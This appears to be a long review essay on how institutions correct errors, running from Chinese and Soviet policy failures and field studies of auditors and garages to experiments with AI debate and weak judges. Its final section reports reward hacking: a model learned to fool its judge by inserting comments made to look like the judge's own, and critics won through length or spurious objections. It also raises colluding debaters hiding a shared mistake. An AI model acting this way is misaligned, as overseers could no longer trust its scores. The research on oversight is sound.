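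To see how much of the real famine this explains, Meng and colleagues estimated what the government would have expected each province to produce and compared it with the actual harvest. Officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, so the researchers reconstructed production from weather, soil, land area and population. Death rates rose with the gap between expected and actual production, and the rule accounted for an estimated 32% to 43% of the famine deaths, depending on the controls. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is still crude, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. These probably include the fervour of some provincial leaders, which another study blamed for about 16%.

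A fixed quota had some justification, because nobody gains by lying about this year's harvest if the quota does not depend on the report. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages and over-reported them to win promotion, much as Soviet managers did. But by fixing the quota, the government ignored true reports as well as false ones.

The Chinese government had also weakened its other sources of information. A political purge in 1957 sent many able officials, including statisticians, to re-education. Mao cut meetings of the top committee from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told the other leaders that he was worried about famine. Many of them did not believe him, Mao dismissed him, and the government ignored his warning when it set that autumn's quotas. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did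 not respond systematically until that summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside and importing more.

The quota was a feature of planning, so the famine doesn't isolate the effect of closed politics. The delay is better evidence of that effect, because a newspaper in region A could have reported in January that the communal kitchens were empty, without waiting for anyone to verify the harvest. China's leaders did eventually learn something. By 1965 they were taking about 10% of the harvest, down from almost 30% in 1960, and the country has had no famine since. But they publicly blamed the famine on the weather and corrupt local officials.

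### Lysenko and Soviet biology

In 1958 Chinese officials ordered peasants to plant seedlings much too close together, partly on the theory that plants of the same species do not compete. The theory came from Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and believed that plants could pass on traits they had acquired from their surroundings. In the 1930s he promised quick gains in yield from soaking and chilling seed. Stalin preferred him to the geneticists, who offered slower improvements through breeding.

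Soviet biologists noticed Lysenko's error. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, argued against Lysenko until the police arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics. Foresters planted trees in dense clusters on Lysenko's advice, and most of the trees died.

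Stalin's death in 1953 made criticism less dangerous but did not end Lysenko's influence. About 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, and he lost the presidency of the academy the next year. But Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, liked his promises and later restored him. Khrushchev had meanwhile bought American hybrid maize, which breeders produce by methods Lysenko condemned. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. Lysenko lost his institute only after that, and inspectors could then examine the records of his experimental farm. He had been powerful for about thirty years, and the state had suppressed genetics for about sixteen of them.

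People remember Lysenko's career because it is an extreme case, so we can't use it to judge how often dictatorships get science wrong. Soviet physicists did excellent work under the same rulers, and some sheltered geneticists in their laboratories. The case does show how long an error can last when its critics have the evidence but cannot safely use it. Biologists in other countries could test Lysenko's claims and reject them, but Soviet biologists had to wait for more than one change of leader.

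### Checking growth figures against night-time light

Governments can't easily correct an economic policy if their statistics are wrong. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for exaggeration in official growth figures by comparing them with satellite measurements of light at night. Electric light tends to increase as an economy grows, and a statistics office can't easily fake it. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, he used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

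Night-time light is a poor guide to the size of any one economy, because a country that builds car factories may brighten less than one that builds motorways. Martinez therefore compared autocracies with democracies, and found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies, even after he allowed for many differences in wealth and economic structure. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After twenty years, an economy reporting such figures would appear about 15% larger than it was. The exaggeration was greater when governments had more reason to inflate their figures or faced weaker checks, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

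Chan and colleagues, who also used night-time light, found that democratic governments over-report growth too, and that their popularity then rises. An overstatement of about 1% was associated with a gain of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government. Elections can therefore give ministers a motive to mislead, so people outside the government need to be able to check the figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compared cities and found less exaggeration where social media carried articles with specific economic data. Articles about growth without such data made no similar difference.

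Rulers may know the truth even when the public figures are false. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly said that he did not trust the official output figures and watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. But a businesswoman, a provincial official or an academic may have only the published figures, so fewer people can notice that a policy is failing. A statistician who does notice may be afraid to say so. Stalin had the officials in charge of the 1937 census shot because he did not like the results.

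### Policy trials in China

Autocracies can still learn. Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried out many policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally, much as Popper recommended. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 such trials between 1980 and 2020, on subjects ranging from carbon trading to farm insurance. About 46% did not lead to a national policy, so the government was evidently willing to drop ideas it had once found promising.

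However, the trials had a serious flaw. The planning commission that oversees many of them says trial sites should be representative of the country, but 80.7% of the trials took place in areas that were richer on average than the areas left out. For half of the trials, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Wang and Yang traced nearly half of this bias to politicians' ambitions. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were more likely to win promotion, and those with the most to gain joined more trials. Ministers also favoured places where they had once worked. When a new minister had previously served in a province, the number of trials the ministry assigned there rose by 29%.

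Ambitious leaders then made sure the trials went well. Local governments spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but other places did not increase their spending when the policy became national. The central government did not fully correct for any of this. When a trial county's income from land sales doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the chance of national adoption rose by 2.9 percentage points.

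On average, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller when it spread beyond the trial sites. The government's only evidence came from people who wanted to persuade it and who chose how the policy was tested, and it did not allow enough for how they made that choice.

One long trial suggests that more representative sampling could help governments avoid policy mistakes. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties gained more control over their finances. The first counties were unusually rich and benefited, while poorer counties that joined later did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the policy to the whole country would have had no net effect, and the government never did so. If the government had decided after the first two years, it might well have made the wrong choice.

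Wang and Yang did not test whether China would have done better without trials, and it probably would not have. Even a biased trial can reveal a disastrous policy before the government adopts it nationwide. But officials in Beijing usually let a failed trial end without an announcement, so other places have less chance to learn from it. A local newspaper or an opposition party would have reason to point out that the trial sites were rich and had spent extra money.

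*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies what happened when the central government took more control. It traces policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and finds that about 80% of new ideas began with local governments. After 2013, innovating no longer improved local officials' chances of promotion, but complying quickly with orders did. Local officials also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

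The industrial policies that came from the centre suited local conditions 18% to 22% less well. For example, provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to. Luo and colleagues estimate that these mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output, and that the costs of centralisation outweighed its benefits by more than four to one. Centralisation did have some benefits, because cities whose leaders were competing for the same promotions had been less likely to copy each other's policies, even good ones. China was a one-party state throughout, so the study supports dispersed decisions more than free speech.

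### Errors that open debate did not stop

Democracies have made large mistakes after long public arguments. In October 2002 the US Congress authorised a war with Iraq, mainly because the government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Some journalists and members of Congress doubted this, but much of the evidence was secret, so they could not easily show what was wrong with it. The debate was open enough to expose the error, but only after the invasion. The government's own inspectors reported in the autumn of 2004 that there had been no stockpiles, and voters re-elected President George W. Bush a few weeks later.

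Britain took even longer to correct a mistake that harmed fewer people. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them because an accounting system called Horizon showed that money was missing. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported in 2009 that the software might be at fault. A judge confirmed its defects in 2019, and Parliament cleared most of the remaining victims in 2024, after a television drama made the story famous. The Post Office held the technical records and told many of the accused that nobody else had complained. Britain had a free press, independent courts and regular elections throughout, but each victim argued alone against an institution with far better information.

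Elections also do less to reduce suffering that is not news. Unlike a famine, the death of a child after years of poor food usually doesn't make headlines or embarrass a minister. Jean Drèze and Sen pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India had avoided famine but not chronic hunger and disease. India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference caused as many deaths about every eight years as China's famine had.

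We know about the Horizon scandal because journalists, lawyers and judges were free to investigate it, while a closed government can keep a similar error out of the record permanently. Counting such scandals therefore cannot show that open societies make more mistakes.

### What averages across countries can't settle

Comparing the growth of all democracies with that of all autocracies avoids picking cases, but the result depends on how countries are classified. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) used eight common classifications and found that autocracy was associated with significantly lower income under five of them, but not under the other three.

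One study separated personalist dictatorships, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, which have a strong ruling party or other institutions. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. Wherever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist regimes accounted for the difference. One possible reason is that a ruler who decides alone, and whose subordinates fear him, gets worse information. But personalist regimes also had more conflict and less private investment, either of which could slow growth without any failure to correct mistakes.

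Given Martinez's result, the apparent tie between institutionalised autocracies and democracies may partly reflect false figures. If these autocracies also overstated their growth by 35%, their true rate would have been about 1.7%, well below that of democracies. This is only an illustration, since his data begin in 1992 and his estimate is for autocracies in general.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Countries often change their form of government during an economic crisis, so a new democracy may grow quickly because it is recovering. Blattman and colleagues adjust for income in the four years before the change but warn that causal claims from such data need caution. Boese and Eberhardt (2021) add in *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Over Night* that many countries liberalise for years before they become democracies, if they ever do, so dating the change to a single year can bias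 the results. Campos (2026) argues in *The Political U* that regimes which mix elections with authoritarian rule do worse than either full democracies or full autocracies. If so, opening up partway could make a country poorer even if full democracy would make it richer.

Economic growth is an imprecise measure of error correction because it also depends on oil prices, wars and how far a country has to catch up. Besley and Burgess avoided much of this problem by measuring how much relief governments provided when crops failed or floods struck. But every state they studied held elections and had newspapers, so they could compare only degrees of openness.

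## Field studies of firms, auditors, rating agencies and scientists

Organisations in the same country and industry share a government, a legal system and many of their customers, so researchers can compare them more fairly than whole countries, and can sometimes run experiments. These studies suggest that competition can correct mistakes or produce them, depending on what a competitor has to do to win.

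### Mills that did not count their defects

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, studied 17 large textile firms near Mumbai and gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants. In the treated plants, consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers adopt better practices. The comparison plants received only the diagnosis.

Many of the practices managers learned were simple, such as recording defects in the cloth, noting how long machines stood idle, tracking stocks and meeting daily about problems. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, treated plants cut defects by about a third and stocks by about a sixth, and raised output by 9.4%. Profits rose by about $325,000 a year. The consultants would normally have charged about $250,000, which an owner paying full price could have recovered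 in roughly nine months.

The 2011 working paper put the productivity gain at 11%, while the version Bloom and colleagues published in 2013 put it at 17% in the first year. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants. The sample was small, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that the owners had been passing up large profits.

Indian firm owners seem to have failed to adopt better management practices mainly because they lacked information. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that owners knew about common practices such as measuring defects but did not believe these would raise profits. They often had never heard of less common ones, such as standard operating procedures. An owner who doubts that measuring defects is worthwhile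 is likely to keep doubting it, because without measurements she has no figures to show what defects cost her.

Market selection theory suggests that better-managed rivals should have driven these firms out. Bloom and colleagues think a shortage of managers' time prevented this. Owners were reluctant to trust people outside the family with senior jobs, so a lack of available relatives could stop a well-run firm from growing even when it could have found more customers. Suppose one mill makes cloth for 85 rupees a metre and another for 100. If the first mill can't expand, buyers still need cloth from the second, whose owner can stay in business without learning why her costs are higher.

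That account of weak competition is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers randomly assigned advice rather than the level of competition. The experiment did establish that the firms could improve quickly once somebody showed them how, so bankruptcy was not the only way to correct their mistakes.

### Improving firms or removing them

Firms in competitive markets tend to be more productive, but this could reflect either learning or selection. Suppose five plants produce 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 tonnes per worker, an average of 100. If competition closes the least productive plant, the average rises to 110 even though no plant has improved. If competition instead leads every plant to raise output per worker by a tenth, the average also rises to 110. A researcher who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart.

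Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tried to separate the possible explanations for the correlation by studying American ready-mix concrete plants. The industry suits the question because concrete hardens quickly, so plants compete mainly with others nearby, and because the product is similar everywhere.

He first tested whether the more productive plants won a larger share of sales where competition was stronger. He then modelled which plants close, so that he could correct for the missing failures when he compared the survivors. Finally, he looked at the whole range of productivity. If selection explained the higher average, competition should mainly remove the least productive plants, as in the town that lost its 60-tonne plant, whereas if the plants themselves improved, productivity should rise among good plants too.

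None of the tests found evidence of greater selection in competitive markets. Backus concluded that productivity responds directly to competition, possibly because plants specialise or because their managers do a better job. This supports the view that competition changes how firms behave, not only which ones survive. It is weaker evidence that managers corrected mistaken beliefs, since they may have already known what to do and just tried harder.

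Each manufacturing census covered more than 5,000 concrete plants, but Backus could not use about a third of them because they were small enough to skip the detailed questionnaire and officials had estimated some of their figures. If small plants are also more likely to fail, he may have missed some selection.

### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds, from AAA downwards, by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors want accurate grades but read them for free. The borrower pays for the grade and would like a high one, because that lowers the interest it has to offer. So, unlike a builder who buys bad concrete, a borrower has little reason to complain or go elsewhere when its grade is too high.

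Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business for decades, and many regulators expected more competition to improve it. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew through mergers and acquisitions. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, which made it possible to compare them. Between the first and second halves of the period from 1995 to 2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

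Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade" when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

One explanation Becker and Milbourn favor is based on reputation. An agency that refuses to inflate a borrower's rating gives up income now to protect its reputation, which brings in business later. That reputation is worth less if the agency expects a rival to take much of the later business. Investors are also slow to notice a careless agency, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating.

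Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead grown in industries where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. They found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Companies' accounts predicted default as well as before, so default had not become harder to predict in general. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later growth using only its 1995 market shares, which later events could not have influenced.

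In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reanalysed the effect of Fitch's market share and found that it had no relation to rating levels once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS did. DBRS, a smaller agency, appears to have been fairly lenient itself. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

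So we can't be sure that competition made credit ratings worse. But neither side of the dispute over corporate bonds found the improvement that regulators had hoped for.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Vehicle emissions tests are a simpler case, because almost every driver wants to pass. Many American states let drivers choose a private garage for the test. The garage risks a penalty if it passes a car that pollutes too much, but failing the car risks losing a customer who may spend thousands of dollars there on repairs and servicing.

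Suppose a customer's future business is worth $500 to the garage, and the expected penalty for passing her car illegally is $100. If there is no other garage nearby, the chance that she leaves after a failed test might be only 10%. Failing the car then costs the garage $50 on average, which is less than the penalty. If there are five rivals nearby, the chance might be 40%. Failing the car then costs $200 on average, so an owner who cares only about money will pass it.

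In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor up to the sixth made garages more lenient, though the first few had the largest effect.

Drivers in crowded areas may own cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues compared two kinds of test. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can cheat by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. Newer cars had a computer-based test that is harder to manipulate. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars, whose results were easier to fake, which would be unlikely if cleaner cars were the explanation.

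New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. They had few loyal customers and, because the price of a test was restricted, they could not attract people with a discount. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. In this market, the new firms that Hayek's argument relies on to challenge established views were the ones most willing to cheat.

Other evidence suggests that cheating is common. In 2001, undercover inspectors in Salt Lake City found nearly 10% of facilities openly testing one car in place of another. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles that should then have been at risk of failing passed immediately.

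Competition gave the garages accurate information about what their customers wanted, but the people who breathed the exhaust were not the customers. Reducing the number of garages might therefore make tests more honest, but it could also lead to long queues and poor service. Another option is to keep several testers and change who chooses and pays them.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court introduced the system in 1996 because inspections had failed to control pollution. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in air and water, and report to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, but the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed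 them.

A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half faced four changes:

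- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid every auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

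Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors did not know this might happen, so the researchers could measure false reporting in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: re-checks | New system: auditors | New system: re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 84% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
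| Airborne particles, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. The second row of the table shows that auditors cheated by reporting most plants at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, probably because very low readings would have looked suspicious. Some of this misreporting continued under the new system.

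The plants with the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the original readings were genuine.

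The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from a truthful report. If the regulator had ignored large violations too, honest audits might not have reduced pollution in the river.

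### What the experiment can separate

The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and re-checks each contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. The sample was too small to test them separately. The three measures probably also depend on one another. Central payment would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if nobody checked whether the auditor had visited.

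The bonuses came a year later, which gives some evidence about their separate effect. Reported pollution in the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the second year began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But this is a comparison over time, so something else that changed at that point could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. Auditors whom the colleges had recently re-checked at an old-system plant became more accurate at other such plants, apparently because they realised they could be re-checked again.

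In the second year, 15 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest people. Higher income alone cannot explain the difference either, because a firm that earned more under the new system had the extra money available for all its audits.

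Auditors still competed in the second year, because their pay depended on how they ranked against one another. They had previously won business by charging low fees and being lenient, but now they earned more by being accurate. The bonus worked because someone could independently check their measurements. An institution that can't repeat the measurement, or must wait ten years for the outcome, would find it harder to design such a bonus.

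Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution, and two years may have been too short for the colleges and auditors to start colluding. The regulator was also unusually willing to learn that its system had failed. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator helped to approve the changes and had members on the study team. In every other audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, so the conflict of interest they found may arise elsewhere, including among evaluators whom AI developers choose and pay.

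### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists, unlike auditors, win recognition partly by showing that others have missed something. Anyone with a better idea can in principle publish it. But the physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used an algorithm to find papers on topics closely related to each scientist's recent work, which gave them more than 3,000 narrow fields. They compared these with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The two groups of fields had grown and shrunk in much the same way until the deaths.

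After a star died, the star's former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while scientists who had not collaborated with the star published about 9% more. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the field before, so the increase was not just the star's established competitors taking over. It was greatest among influential papers. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations, but no more of the least-cited ones.

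The newcomers addressed the field's central questions, but drew on more recent work from elsewhere and were less likely to build on the star's papers. While the star was alive, the field apparently missed ideas that other scientists could have supplied.

Few of the 452 stars could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most eminent stars, which fits this explanation.

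Co-authors may have continued to protect a field after the star's death. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, outsiders published about 14% more papers when few or none of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels, but showed no clear increase when more of them had. Outsiders also seemed to enter fields less readily when the papers were unusually close in topic or cited one another more than in other fields. The researchers treat these comparisons as suggestive because the fields may differ in other ways.

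This obstacle is much milder than the one Soviet geneticists faced under Lysenko, since nobody arrested the outsiders or banned their papers. But a right to challenge the leading view does little to correct it if people with different ideas expect to lose and choose another topic.

The study does not show that the stars were wrong. Citations measure how much attention a paper receives, not whether it is true, and the new papers rarely overturned what the field already believed. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's field replaced research they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant figure may help a young field by providing shared methods and assumptions, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

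## Experiments with competing and debating AI systems

Unlike Azoulay and colleagues, researchers who study AI systems can hold contests on questions whose answers they already know, repeat the contests thousands of times and change one rule at a time. They have tested whether a debate between two models helps a weaker judge find the truth, and what models learn to do when they are rewarded for winning.

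### Two models and a weaker judge

Developers train AI models partly by having people or other models rate their answers. This works less well when the model knows more than the rater, because a wrong answer that looks right can earn a high rating. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a remedy. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a person or a weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.

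Suppose a model claims that a 5,000-line program for opening a dam's gates is safe. An engineer can't check the whole program in an afternoon. But if a rival model points out that line 212 opens the gates whenever a sensor fails, she can check that line. The first model then has to defend line 212, and if its defense is false, the rival can expose that too. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, models trained to win should learn to argue for true answers.

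The case for AI debate resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's case for paid advocates. Their advocates could only hide evidence, but an AI debater can also make it up, so the judge has to be able to check at least some of the debaters' claims.

Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer. In most experiments, that answer is wrong half the time. The early results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid a story from the judges and let skilled human debaters quote from it. Judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that AI debaters could also help in this setting. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. A speaker in *Empirical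 Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, noted that the comparison somewhat overstated debate's advantage because the AI judge believed the single adviser about 90% of the time.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate still beat the single adviser, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise read.

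### When people judge

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. They questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser over three rounds, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

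Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments about little-known technologies. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading arguments by copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model from Anthropic.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the model they could consult was usually right. Its own answer was right exactly three times out of four. Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer.

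| Experiment | How often the single adviser was right | Judges right with a single adviser | Judges right after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 50% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 69% | 73% |

Judges were right more often each time when they heard both sides, though the difference in Recchia and colleagues' study could be due to chance. How much this result matters depends on the second column of the table. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right about 84% of the time after an adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time after one argued for a falsehood. The 60% in the table is the average of these two figures. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would do about as well as with a debate, and better with a more reliable adviser.

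Recchia and colleagues' participants could have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who talked to the model without first reading both arguments scored significantly lower. Reading the arguments helped mainly when the model was wrong, which is when supervision matters most, since someone who always defers never catches an error. But people who had read both arguments were worse at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. The models dated from 2023, and as models improve, it becomes harder to score higher than someone who always defers.

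The accuracy gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment overstates the benefit of debate. The share of judges who chose the right statement rose 16 points, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser. But guessing between two statements should give the right answer half the time, so accuracy would probably have risen to about 50% if the judges had learned nothing and guessed again. The gap between 57.6% and 50% is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit.

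Both experiments suggest that debate can help people who start with the wrong idea. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges, accuracy rose by about seven points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. A single adviser did the most harm when it argued against a judge's correct first answer, because about half of the judges then gave that answer up. When there were two debaters, one of them defended the correct answer.

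Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges who had read the same debate. When they gave confident judges more weight, groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting judges discuss the debate before they gave a final answer did not improve accuracy.

### When models judge

People are too slow and expensive to judge millions of training examples, so a weaker model would often have to do it. Carro and colleagues found that the results varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this could be chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model.

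Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason by pairing five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself, which makes it a stronger single adviser than a model that has to defend a random answer.

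Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting bad solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, neither was true. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the unsuccessful pairs' judges, a small OpenAI model. It did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It seems to have relied on the criticism instead of checking. Since the two conditions were always met or unmet together, the results from these five pairs don't show whether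 one of them would be enough.

A single criticism was also about as useful as a full debate. Further rounds of rebuttal hardly changed the verdicts, so a developer who wants to label answers could save money by asking for only one independent criticism.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the judge mattered most. On questions about common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability rose, while making the debaters more capable had little effect on who won. This is encouraging if a good judge can be built, but the experiment assumed that the two debaters would really argue against each other. Two models that cooperated could both keep quiet about the same mistake.

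### Training models to win

The 2018 proposal was a training method, but in most of these experiments the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories the judges could not read, and found that the judges became more accurate. Training a single adviser to persuade did not have this effect.

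In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. A weaker model acted as judge, and its verdicts were used for training, while the correct answers were used only to measure progress. In the simpler version, the model submitted a solution and the judge rated it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution.

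Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. Avoiding the later decline in accuracy probably matters more than this gain of two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

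The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. They think debate training will teach the players to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them. In a similar experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that their critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solutions improved.

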